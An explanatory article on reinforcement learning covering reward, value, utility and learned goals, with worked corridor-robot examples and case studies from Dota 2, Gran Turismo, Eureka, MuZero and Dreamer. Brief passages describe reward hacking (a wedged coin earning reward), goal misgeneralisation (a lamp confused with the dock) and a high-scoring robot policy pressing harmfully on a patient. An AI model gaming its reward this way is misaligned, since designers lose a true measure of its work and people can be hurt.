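# Hand-Coded Rewards and Learned Goals in Reinforcement Learning

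## Reward, value, utility and goals: what the words mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical score after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score over time. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and the video game Dota, race simulated cars, and balance a pole on a moving cart. Mathewson (2024) notes in *The Reward Problem* that a human most often programs the scoring rule explicitly. Such a rule is hand-coded, meaning that people write it as a formula or a program instead of fitting it to data. The system learns from experience how the world responds and which actions score well.

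This arrangement raises the question of whether writing the scoring rule by hand also determines what the trained system aims at. Discussing that question requires distinguishing between reward, value, utility and goal, which seem similar but refer to different things.

### The agent's loop

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), defines the agent as the learner and decision-maker, and the environment as everything the agent interacts with. At each discrete time step, the agent receives an observation of the environment's current state and picks an action. One step later, it receives a reward, which is always a single number, and the environment is in a new state.

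Researchers write this loop down as a Markov decision process, or MDP. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual list of parts:

- the set of states the environment can be in;
- the set of actions open to the agent;
- the transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action;
- the reward function, which assigns a number to what happens at each step;
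- the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a later reward counts against an earlier one.

"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must include everything about the past that affects the future. In one of their examples, a robot collects empty cans. If it starts a search with a low battery, it may end up stranded, so the state must include the battery level.

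The agent follows a policy, a rule that gives an action (or a probability for each action) in every state. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent gets more reward.

### A robot in a corridor

Suppose a robot is in a straight corridor with a charging dock at one end. At each step it can move one place toward the dock or one place away. Its designers write a reward function that gives +1 on the step that brings the robot to the dock and 0 on every other step. A run ends when the robot docks. They set the discount factor at 0.9.

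The robot's training favours policies with a high expected return, which is the discounted sum of all the rewards to come:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ the one after, and so on, so a reward k steps ahead counts for γᵏ⁻¹ of its face value. A robot one step from the dock that heads straight for it collects the +1 on its next move, and its return is 1. From two steps away the return is 0.9, and from three steps away it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. These numbers are the values of the three places. Each follows from its neighbour: the value of a place is the reward on the next step plus 0.9 times the value of the place that step leads to. (This relation is called the Bellman equation.)

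The discount can express part of what a designer wants, though it may look like a technicality. With γ = 1, every place in the corridor would have a value of 1, and a robot that wandered for an hour before docking would score as well as one that drove straight to the dock. Sutton and Barto give a similar problem as an exercise, in which a maze robot gets +1 for escaping and never gets any faster. Designers who care about speed can set γ below 1 or change the reward to −1 for every step before arrival.

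Values also depend on the policy. Suppose the corridor has only those three places, with a wall behind the third, and the robot moves toward or away from the dock with equal probability. The values drop to about 0.74, 0.52 and 0.43, although the reward function and the discount have not changed.

The agent learns these values instead of having them typed in. A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate for each action in each place and corrects it after every move. Suppose all the estimates start at 0, and each correction moves an estimate halfway toward the sum of the reward just received and 0.9 times the best estimate at the next place. After one run from three steps away, only the estimate for the final move has changed, from 0 to 0.5. After a second run it is 0.75, and the estimate for the move before it has risen to 0.225. The third run changes the estimate for the first move. With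 enough runs, the estimates for moving toward the dock settle at 1 for the last move, 0.9 for the one before it and 0.81 for the first. A value function is a learned estimate of this kind, which predicts the total future reward from a situation.

Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts what will happen next given an action. The robot can then use a planner, a procedure that compares imagined courses of action and picks the one with the best score. This lets the robot test routes without driving them.

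| Part | In the corridor | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward function | +1 on docking, 0 otherwise | People write it |
| Discount factor | 0.9 | People write it |
| States and actions | Places; toward or away | People choose them |
| Transition rule | What the wheels and floor do | The physical corridor, or the code of a simulator |
| Value function | 1, 0.9, 0.81 | The robot learns it |
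| Policy | Move toward the dock | The robot learns it |
| World model | Moving forward from the third place leads to the second | The robot learns it, if it has one |

Suppose a lamp stands beside the dock throughout training. The reward function does not depend on the lamp; it might only test an electrical contact inside the dock. But the robot steers by camera, and every run that ends at the dock also ends at the lamp. "Reach the dock" and "reach the lamp" earn the same reward on every run, so no amount of training in that corridor can distinguish the two goals. A robot whose value function tracks distance to the lamp will have exactly the right values during training.

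### Terms that are easy to confuse

The reward signal is the stream of numbers the agent actually receives, whatever produced them. The reward function is the rule that is supposed to produce them. If a coin wedges itself into the dock's contact, the robot may receive +1 while standing at the far end of the corridor, and its training will treat that number like any other. (Getting high reward in a way the designers did not want is known as reward hacking.)

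A value function forecasts long-run reward. When the robot is two steps from the dock, the next reward is 0 but the value is 0.9. If someone moves the dock, the values will be out of date until the robot has collected enough new rewards to correct them.

A reward model is a learned predictor of reward. Engineers train it on the rewards an agent has received or on human judgements. When the agent is two steps from the dock, a good reward model predicts 0 for the next move, while the value function gives 0.9. A planner can use the model to score imagined steps. Engineers can also use its predictions as the reward signal, in which case the reward function is no longer hand-coded. A reward model trained only on camera images that show the lamp and the dock together can mistake the lamp for the dock, an error the electrical contact cannot make.

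Utility comes from decision theory, and its starting point is preferences. A utility function ranks outcomes by number, and people use one either to describe an agent's choices or to make them. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, build on a classical theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which concerns preferences between gambles and puts four conditions on them:

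- completeness: for any two gambles, one is preferred or the two are equally good;
- transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C;
- independence: mixing the same third gamble into both options, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred;
- continuity: if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if someone can assign a number to each outcome so that the preferred gamble always has the higher expected number. The scale and zero point of these numbers are arbitrary. The definition doesn't involve training or any signal, and an observer could write down a utility function for a robot that contains nothing like one.

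Utility and reward do connect, under a further condition. Bowling and colleagues prove that a utility function u can be broken up into step-by-step rewards, in the form

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

when placing the same step t in front of two histories always scales the strength of the preference between them by the same factor, γ(t). A history here is a sequence of observations and actions, and t·h is the history h with the step t placed before it. In the corridor, the history that starts three steps out has utility 0 + 0.9 × (0 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.81, which is the value from before.

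A simple wish can break the condition. Suppose the designers assign a utility of 1 to docking after sweeping the floor and 0 to doing only one of the two, and no sensor shows whether the floor is clean. A utility function can express this because it applies to whole histories, but a reward that depends only on the latest step must be the same for docking whether or not the robot has swept. Rewarding the sweeping itself would rank sweeping and then docking above docking alone, but it would also reward a robot that sweeps and never docks. The designers could instead define the reward as the change in utility at each step, but computing it would generally require remembering the whole history so far.

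These conditions bear on the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) argues that the conditions limit the goals the hypothesis covers. Completeness requires the designer to rank every pair of outcomes, including ones that pit happiness against justice, which some philosophers hold to be incomparable. Independence excludes certain risk-sensitive goals. Replacing the single number with several does not remove every such limit, as *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out. These limits hardly matter for a robot and a dock, but they become more serious when the intended goal, which is what the designers want the system to bring about, involves trade-offs that people themselves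 cannot settle.

A learned goal is what a trained agent's behaviour consistently aims at, including in situations unlike its training. To find out what the corridor robot has learned, someone could move the lamp to the other end of the corridor, leave the reward code unchanged, and watch where the robot goes. The robot might still drive to the dock. It might drive competently to the lamp, which would be a case of goal misgeneralisation, the pursuit of an unintended goal that earned the same reward as the intended one during training. It might also turn in circles, in which case it is doubtful that it has a goal in this sense.

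### Does the reward belong to the environment or to the agent?

In the textbook formalism, the reward function is part of the environment. Sutton and Barto count anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. This includes a robot's motors and sensors, and also the computation of its reward, even if that computation runs on a chip inside the robot. Their reason is that the reward defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will. The agent may still know the formula for the reward.

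Hand-coding the reward suits researchers who build their own test environments. In Cart Pole, the standard pole-balancing task, the reward is part of the environment's code. Mathewson points out that this allows different agents to be compared fairly, because the same rule is used to score them all. The drawback is that the real world, unlike a simulator, has no reward programmed into it.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) calls the usual diagram "seriously misleading" as an account of animals. Food does not send a number to the animal that eats it; a system in the animal's own brain, such as the dopamine system, generates the reward signal. The paper therefore divides the environment into external and internal parts and places the source of reward in the internal part, within the organism. Barto also co-wrote the textbook, and both accounts put the reward beyond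 the learning component's reach. So far the disagreement is mostly about whether "agent" means that component or the whole creature. The mathematics allows either placement. Bowling and colleagues cover both the case where the agent can compute the reward from its own observations and the case where an outside designer supplies it.

If the reward function is part of the agent, one can ask whether it is a good one, but answering requires a separate standard. Singh and colleagues use a fitness function, which scores the agent's whole lifetime, and search for the reward function that leads a learning agent to the highest fitness.

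In one experiment, an agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained one point of fitness for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while thirsty. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions. Those that mirrored fitness, and so ignored thirst, did worse than many others. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was hungry but not thirsty, so thirst lowered the reward by 0.04. Reward functions that made relief from thirst too attractive also did badly, because the agent drank when it should have been eating.

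In a second experiment, the food was in boxes, and in one condition there was none for the first half of the agent's life. The best reward function in that condition penalized hunger slightly less when a box was half open. Agents with that reward function learned to open boxes before the boxes held any food, so they could already do it when the food appeared.

These experiments used tiny worlds and searched a small set of rewards, but they show that a reward function that states the designers' aim exactly is not always the one that best achieves it, at least for a learner with limited time and experience. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis apply the idea to engineering and treat the agent's internal reward as something a designer selects to serve the designer's own goals. This scheme still involves hand-coding, since in the experiments people wrote the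 fitness function and a search procedure found the reward.

Neither placement represents the learned goal separately. Abel and colleagues observe that the field has a standard mathematical model of the environment, the MDP, but no standard model of the agent. The reward function is one of the MDP's five parts, but the trained robot's goal (dock, lamp or something else) is not. The formalism therefore leaves open whether writing the reward by hand determines what a system aims at. Answering that question requires looking at how people write rewards and what agents do after training on them.

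## How reward functions are coded by hand

Some reward functions need only a single line of code. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and receives +1 for every step the pole stays up. The total reward for a run is the number of steps the agent kept the pole balanced, which is what the designers care about. The simulator already tracks the pole's angle, so the program only has to compare it with a limit.

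The rule for Go looks just as short. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, received 0 on every move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Mathewson points out that who wins at Go depends partly on agreement between the players. Human players stop when neither has anything left to gain, then agree on which stones are dead. A program needs a result it can compute, so AlphaGo's developers used the Tromp-Taylor rules, which count every stone left on the board as alive and give any position a definite score. Other rule sets nearly always produce the same winner, but when they don't, an agent trained this way will play for the Tromp-Taylor win.

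### Dota 2: a weighted sum

Dota 2 is a video game in which two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI trained a system called OpenAI Five to play it, and in April 2019 the system beat the world champions. A game takes about 20,000 moves, by the count OpenAI (2018) gave when it announced the system, while a game of Go usually ends within 150. With one reward at the very end, it is hard to work out which of 20,000 moves mattered. (Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.)

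The team therefore also rewarded events that human players generally regard as good. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives the full list of weights, which includes these:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winning the game | 5 | All five heroes |
| Destroying a barracks | 6 | All five heroes |
| Gaining one unit of gold | 0.006 | The hero who gains it |
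| Gaining one unit of experience | 0.002 | The hero who gains it |
| Change in health, as a fraction of the maximum | 2 | The hero affected |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who kills |
| Each second in the wrong part of the map | −0.15 | The hero in the wrong place |

The designers deliberately gave a kill a negative reward of −0.6. A kill also brings gold and experience, which earn rewards of their own (300 gold would be worth 1.8), and the negative reward keeps the total in proportion. The reward for health follows a curve that makes health count for more when a hero has little left. Falling from full health to half lowers the reward by about 0.56, and falling from half to zero lowers it by about 1.44. The team set this curve once and never tuned it.

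The program then subtracts the enemy team's average reward from each hero's, since whatever helps one side hurts the other. It also multiplies every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, so after half an hour a barracks is worth about 1.3 instead of 6. Heroes grow so powerful that rewards from late fights would otherwise keep the agent from learning much from the opening. A setting called "team spirit" mixes each hero's own reward with the team's average. The designers wanted heroes to act for the whole team, but they started training with a low setting because individual rewards made it easier to tell which of a hero's actions had earned them.

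Rewarding hand-picked events clearly saved a lot of training time, but it remains unknown whether an agent could have reached championship level without those rewards. OpenAI had already trained a one-against-one agent on wins and losses alone. It learned about ten times more slowly than the agent with the detailed reward and reached a skill rating of 70, compared with 90 for the best version. The 2019 paper reports a similar small experiment with five-against-five play. On its rating scale, random play scores 0 and a scripted program that can beat beginners scores about 105. The agent trained only on results reached 155, though it needed far more games than the comparison agent to reach a given level. It played the opening less well but learned to coordinate fights near the end. The version that beat the world champions scored 254, but it also had far more training, so the gap doesn't show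 how much the detailed reward contributed.

The weights can also contain ordinary programming errors. One version of OpenAI Five beat amateur teams while its code had a bug that heavily penalized reaching level 25.

### Gran Turismo: revising the reward after watching the agent

Gran Turismo Sophy is a racing agent that Sony AI trained in the PlayStation game Gran Turismo. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes its reward as a hand-tuned weighted sum of up to eight terms. The main term is progress, measured as how many metres the car has advanced along the centre line since the last observation.

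A car can gain metres by cutting a corner, so the designers stopped counting progress while the car was off the course. They also added a penalty proportional to the time off course times the square of the speed. On one track, leaving out this penalty lowered the share of laps within bounds from 98% to 90% and made the average lap 0.6 seconds slower. On Sarthe, the fastest track, squaring the speed would have made the penalty very large, so the team used the unsquared speed there and doubled the penalty at two difficult chicanes. Other terms penalized hitting walls and, on the slower tracks, sliding tyres.

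This was enough for the agent to beat the best human drivers when it was alone on the track, but not in traffic. The agent learned to stay behind a fast opponent, because it could make plenty of progress there without risking a crash. The team added a bonus for gaining ground on nearby cars and an equal penalty for losing ground to them.

Collisions were harder to code. In competitive racing, human stewards use a lot of context to decide who is to blame for a crash, but the game only reports that two cars touched. The designers tried several formulas for assigning blame, but as the formulas became more precise, test drivers and stewards found the resulting agents much too aggressive. The team finally penalized every collision regardless of fault, a stricter rule than the one human drivers race under, and added further penalties for the collisions most likely to be unacceptable.

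Sophy lost its first team match, in July 2021, by 86 points to 70, and won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. Its developers had made small changes to the reward in between, but they had also enlarged the network and changed the training and the practice opponents, so the improvement can't be attributed to the reward alone. Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact in the October match.

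### Reward shaping

Most terms in the Dota 2 and Gran Turismo rewards are examples of reward shaping, which adds rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Shaping can change which policy is best.

Take the corridor robot, which gets +1 for docking and has a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose its designers add a bonus of 1 for every step toward the dock. From two steps away, driving straight in earns 1 on the first move and 2 on the second (the bonus plus the docking reward), for a return of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. But the robot could also step forward, step back, and repeat this forever. It would then collect 1 on every other move, and its return would be

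1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26.

The best policy is now never to dock.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that bonuses of a certain form are always safe. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), called a potential, to every state s. The bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Adding F to a reward function leaves the best policy unchanged. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses over a run that starts in state s₀:

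[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

Every term after −Φ(s₀) cancels against its neighbour, so the whole sum is −Φ(s₀). That number depends on where the agent starts and not on what it does. All policies gain or lose the same amount, and their order stays the same. (If runs can end, the final state needs a potential of 0.)

In the corridor, let the potential be 0 two steps from the dock and 1 one step from it. Moving forward gives a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = +0.9, and moving back gives 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The backward move comes one step later, so its bonus is discounted by a factor of 0.9, and a full loop earns 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0. The final move onto the dock earns the docking reward of 1 and a bonus of −1, so the direct route is worth 0.9 in total, the same as before shaping. Without the factor γ in the formula, the bonuses would be +1 and −1, and each loop would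 earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that a bonus of any other form will change the best policy in some environment. Designers still have to choose the potential. The ideal choice would be the value function of the best policy, because the best action would then earn 0 and every worse one a negative number, so the agent could see at once what to do. But the agent is supposed to learn that value function, so a designer who writes a potential is guessing at it in advance.

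OpenAI modelled its Dota 2 reward loosely on potential-based shaping, though the paper says that the method's guarantee of leaving the optimal policy unchanged doesn't apply. For example, a hero receives a reward when it gains gold but doesn't lose that reward when it spends the gold.

### How well experts do it

Most designers work by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, surveyed 24 reinforcement learning experts, and 92% had designed their latest reward function that way. The researchers then watched 30 people from four American research universities, most of them doctoral students, design a reward function. Each had an hour to choose the reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings, and received $40, plus another $10 for finishing in the top ten.

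The task was a 200-step version of the food-and-water grid world from Singh and colleagues, again with one point for each step on which the agent was not hungry. Participants wrote the reward by filling in four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Almost all participants (97%) shaped the reward, although they could have copied the score (1 when not hungry, 0 otherwise) and every available algorithm could have learned from it.

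Only 47% of participants submitted a reward function whose best policy was right wherever the food and water were. The other 53% had specified the wrong task, although 83% of participants had a reward that worked when food and water were in adjacent corners. One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best and being both was worst, and gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. Each number looks sensible by itself, but 0.3 on every step adds up, so the best policy was to stand at the water and drink indefinitely. Most participants (83%) ranked situations this way, and only 30% mentioned that rewards accumulate.

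Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of the participants they could check had overfitted their reward, meaning that they had tried and rejected another reward function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. The overfitting is less serious than this figure suggests, because participants were trying to get the best result from their own choice of algorithm, and a reward that suits one learner may not suit another. Booth and colleagues found that this effect was strong in computer experiments. They ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents performed after training on them, first with a discount factor of 0.99 and then with 0.8. The two rankings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical order).

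The study covers a single toy task with a known correct score, which real projects often lack. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) also found a preference for shaping in a user study on a simulated moon landing, where 10 of 11 participants chose rewards that gave frequent feedback over ones that came only with the outcome.

### When a language model writes the code

If people write rewards by trial and error, a program can take over the trials. NVIDIA's Eureka (2023) did this with GPT-4, in a loop:

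1. The language model reads a description of the task and the source code of the environment, and writes a batch of reward functions in Python. The default is 16, according to *RF-Agent* (2026), which presents a later system of the same kind.
2. The system trains a separate policy on each reward function.
3. A fitness function scores the trained policies on the task itself.
4. The system keeps the reward function with the best score, and shows the model that score and how each part of the reward changed during training. The model then writes a new batch.

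*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of this loop on a task where a robot arm has to press a button. All eight candidate rewards ran without errors, but the success rates of the resulting policies ranged from 0% to 89%. The search also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate needs a full training run. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) reports that Eureka matched human experts' reward design in 83% of 29 environments.

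Later systems changed how the search works. RF-Agent explores a tree of possible revisions, and *R^2E* (2026) gives copies of the model different roles. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) applied the approach to Sophy's game. It produced superhuman racers more consistently than earlier work had, along with two kinds of driving that nobody had tried to train in the game before. According to the paper, the process still needs to become more efficient and reliable.

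It is less clear that the added machinery helps. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods on simulated robots with equal training budgets. REvolve, which evolves several populations of reward functions, was the strongest on three of the four sets of tasks, and none of the other methods consistently beat the rest. Only four of the 30 individual design choices the researchers tested clearly helped, and these were simple ones, such as summarizing the feedback for the model. Extra rounds brought less and less improvement. The researchers think this is because the generated rewards are mostly weighted sums, like the one for Dota 2, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights.

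High scores didn't guarantee sensible behaviour either. Two of the researchers watched videos of the trained robots. On walking and crawling tasks for a simulated humanoid, nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's hand-coded reward, and the researchers judged all nine unnatural.

### What people still write

A reward function from Eureka is a fixed program that anyone can read, but it is not strictly hand-coded, because no person wrote it. It is also not a reward model, because nobody fitted it to examples of reward. Singh and colleagues distinguish the reward function R, which the agent is trained on, from the fitness function F, which scores the result. The search looks for the R that maximizes F(A(R)), where A trains an agent on R. In Eureka, the language model writes R, but people wrote F. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control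 tasks* (2025) points out that the search still depends on a performance measure that exists beforehand.

Some systems start from reward code written by people. *EvoNav* (2026), which designs rewards for robots moving through crowds, gives a language model a simple reward function from an earlier project and asks for variations.

Other systems have delegated F to a model. The RDA method uses a vision-language model to judge from video frames whether the robot completed the task. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) ran a small version of Eureka's loop in which GPT-6 Astra built the simulated task and the evaluator, then searched for a reward.

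| | Gran Turismo Sophy | Eureka | RDA | Eureka's loop with GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated task | People | People | People | Language model |
| Reward code | People | Language model | Language model | Language model |
| Score for the trained agent | People | People | Vision-language model | Evaluator built by the language model |

Judging policies without the benchmark score can work. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the best method that never saw the score, a modified RDA, ranked above all but one of the published methods that did. But a judge that works from video can miss important details. Even human raters' judgments of whether a robot had completed its task correlated strongly with the benchmark only for simple arm movements (0.78), and weakly for robots assisting patients (0.36). Force, for example, is hard to see on video. One policy for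 scratching a patient's itch scored well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

Once people have delegated both the reward and the score, they mainly write the task description. The researchers found that some of the descriptions they had been using were inaccurate. Even an accurate description usually states what the robot should achieve but omits most of how it should behave while doing so.

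## How agents with a learned world model score imagined futures

A reward function scores what has happened, but planning also requires scores for what might happen. Suppose the corridor robot has learned a world model, and its planner simulates driving two places forward. The model predicts that the robot will end up in the dock. The contact inside the real dock is still open, so the robot has received no +1, and the score for this predicted outcome has to come from another source.

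Engineers can score a situation predicted by the world model by running the hand-coded reward function on it, or they can train a reward model and use its prediction. They can also give the planner a picture of the goal and measure how closely the predicted situation matches it. The planner runs the hand-coded reward function only in the first case.

### Running the coded reward on predicted states

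The most direct method is to give the formula to the part of the system that does the imagining. Deisenroth and Rasmussen (2011), in *PILCO*, did this for control tasks where data is scarce. Deisenroth, Fox and Rasmussen (2015), in *Gaussian Processes for Data-Efficient Learning in Robotics and Control*, describe the method in full. In one of their tasks, a cart has to swing a hanging pendulum upright and balance it. PILCO works in a loop:

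1. It applies random forces to the cart and records what happens.
2. It fits a world model to the recordings. The model is a Gaussian process, which gives a prediction together with a margin of uncertainty.
3. It predicts the next 2.5 seconds under the current policy and adds up the expected cost of the predicted states.
4. It adjusts the policy to lower that cost, and repeats steps 3 and 4 until the policy stops improving.
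5. It runs the policy on the cart, adds the new data to the old, and returns to step 2.

A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. People wrote this one as a formula:

c(x) = 1 − exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance between the tip of the pendulum and its target, and σ sets how close the tip must get before the cost falls. For a pendulum 0.5 metres long, the designers set σ to 0.25 metres. When the pendulum hangs straight down, its tip is 1 metre from the target and the cost is 0.9997 per step. The cost is 0.39 at 0.25 metres and 0 at the target. In simulation, PILCO solved the task in about 95% of test runs after 15 to 20 seconds of experience.

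Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, kept the coded reward but replaced the Gaussian process with neural networks. Their system, PETS, has no learned policy. At every step a planner looks for the sequence of actions that maximizes

E[r(s_t, a_t)] + E[r(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})] + … + E[r(s_{t+T}, a_{t+T})],

where r is the given reward function, the states after the first are predictions, and E is an average over those predictions. The planner samples many action sequences and follows each one through the world model with 20 imagined copies of the current state. It applies r at every imagined step and averages the totals. Then it samples again near the sequences that scored best. After a few rounds it carries out only the first action of the winning sequence, observes the result, and plans again from there.

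The training data for the PETS world model contains states, actions and next states, but no rewards. Chua and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the same model can serve for other tasks in the same environment. If the corridor robot worked this way, its designers could move the +1 to the far end of the corridor by editing one line, and the next plan would head there. On a simulated running robot called the half-cheetah, PETS also needed only an eighth as much data as one leading method without a world model and 1/125 as much as another.

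This works only if the formula's inputs can be computed from the predicted state. PILCO's cost depends on the position of the pendulum's tip, which follows from the predicted angle and cart position. A robot that steers by camera has no such list of quantities. Its world model might predict the next image, or an internal code for the image, and a formula that depends on the state of an electrical contact can't be computed from either.

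### Learning a copy of the reward

MuZero, which Schrittwieser and colleagues at DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2020, plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games. It plans without a simulator of the game, using three neural networks:

- The representation network turns the observations so far into an internal state: s⁰ = h(o₁, …, o_t).
- The dynamics network takes an internal state and an imagined action, and predicts a reward and the next internal state: (rᵏ, sᵏ) = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ).
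- The prediction network takes an internal state and gives a probability for each move and a value: (pᵏ, vᵏ) = f(sᵏ).

The planner is a tree search that spends most of its effort on the moves that look best so far. It scores an imagined line of k moves as

r¹ + γr² + … + γᵏ⁻¹rᵏ + γᵏvᵏ.

Suppose a corridor robot built like this is two steps from the dock and imagines moving forward once. If the dynamics network predicts a reward of 0.02 and the prediction network gives the next place a value of 0.97, the imagined move scores 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.97 = 0.893. This is close to the correct score of 0.9, although the robot computed it without running the reward function.

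The reward function enters only through training. The system takes a stretch of recorded play and feeds the networks the actions that the agent really took. It then adjusts them to reduce the loss

L = Σ [ℓʳ(u_{t+k}, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(z_{t+k}, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(π_{t+k}, pᵏ)] + c‖θ‖²,

with the sum running from k = 0 to 5. The first term compares each predicted reward with the reward u that the agent received. The second compares each predicted value with z, which in Atari is the sum of the next ten rewards plus a later value estimate, and in board games is the final result. The third trains the move probabilities to match those from the tree search, and the last keeps the networks' weights θ small.

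For board games, DeepMind set MuZero's reward term to zero, because the only reward comes at the end and the value estimate already predicts it. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, had the rules of the game available during its search, so it could use the true result when an imagined game ended. MuZero uses its own value estimate even at that point. People still wrote the rule that decides who won each training game, and MuZero learns from those results, but it doesn't use the rule during its search.

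Nothing in MuZero's loss requires the internal state to resemble the board or the screen. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *HarmonyDream*, call this implicit model learning and contrast it with explicit methods, which also predict what the agent will observe.

The best-known explicit methods are the Dreamer agents, a series that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2020. A Dreamer world model compresses each observation into an internal state z, predicts the next z from the current one and an action, and has separate output layers, or heads, that reconstruct the image and predict the reward from z. DreamerV3, which first appeared in 2023, doesn't search for a plan when it has to act. It trains a policy in advance on imagined runs. Each run starts from a recorded situation and continues for 15 steps, with the policy choosing the actions and the reward head scoring the results.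 The policy learns to increase the return

R_t = r̂_t + γĉ_t[(1 − λ)v_{t+1} + λR_{t+1}],

where r̂ is the predicted reward, ĉ is the predicted probability that the episode continues, and v is a learned value. The number λ sets how far the estimate relies on the imagined rewards further along and how far on the value of the next state. Hafner and colleagues started the reward head's output weights at zero, because a randomly initialized head can predict large rewards that don't exist and delay learning.

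DreamerV3 was the first system to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human recordings or a staged curriculum. Minecraft has no score for collecting diamonds, so people wrote a reward. The agent receives +1 the first time in each episode it obtains each of these twelve items: a log, a plank, a stick, a crafting table, a wooden pickaxe, cobblestone, a stone pickaxe, iron ore, a furnace, an iron ingot, an iron pickaxe and a diamond. It also loses 0.01 for each heart of health lost and gains 0.01 for each heart restored. Because a second log earns nothing, the reward depends on the agent's history. The designers therefore included in the observation the largest number of each item the agent had held so far.

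This is reward shaping of the kind OpenAI used for Dota 2, with the steps to a diamond written out as a list. But the policy trains on the reward head's predictions of these milestones, so if someone deleted the diamond from the list halfway through training, the policy would keep learning to find diamonds until enough new data had changed the reward head.

Dreamer 4 (2025) also found diamonds, but it learned only from recordings of people playing. Hafner and colleagues first trained its world model on the video. They then added a reward head and a policy, which started by imitating the human players, and improved the policy in imagination. The agent found a diamond in fewer than 1% of its test games and obtained an iron pickaxe much more often. It never practised in the real game, so if the reward head had scored a useless event as a milestone, no new experience would have corrected it.

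### Competition between reward and observation inside one model

An explicit world model must predict both an image and a reward, and the image accounts for far more numbers. A 64-by-64 colour image has 12,288 of them, and a reward is one. DreamerV2 trains its world model on a weighted sum of three losses:

L = w_o L_o + w_r L_r + w_d L_d

The three losses measure errors in the reconstructed observation, the predicted reward, and the predicted next internal state. Each had a weight of 1 by default. Ma and colleagues found that, on simulated robot-arm tasks, the reward loss was about a hundred times smaller than the observation loss. Training was therefore driven mostly by image errors, including errors in details that had nothing to do with the task.

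Raising the weight w_r to 10 or 100 made the agents learn much faster. To see why, the researchers trained agents on one fixed set of recordings of a task in which a robot arm lifts a lever. With the default weight, the world model had learned that the lever moves when the arm moves. It predicted the wrong movements and rewards, and the agent trained on those predictions failed to lift the lever. With w_r at 100, the model tracked more accurately whether the lever was up.

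HarmonyDream sets the weights automatically. It starts by replacing each loss L with L/σ + log σ, where σ is a learned number. Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives −L/σ² + 1/σ = 0, so σ = L, and every loss is scaled to about 1. But a reward loss of 0.01 would then get a weight of 100, which can make training unstable. HarmonyDream therefore uses log(1 + σ) instead of log σ, which gives a loss of 0.01 a weight of about 9.5. With this change, agents succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at an assembly task and more than 75% at a pushing task, where DreamerV2 had learned nothing useful. The gains were small on benchmarks with clean backgrounds and large target objects, where the image contains little to distract the model.

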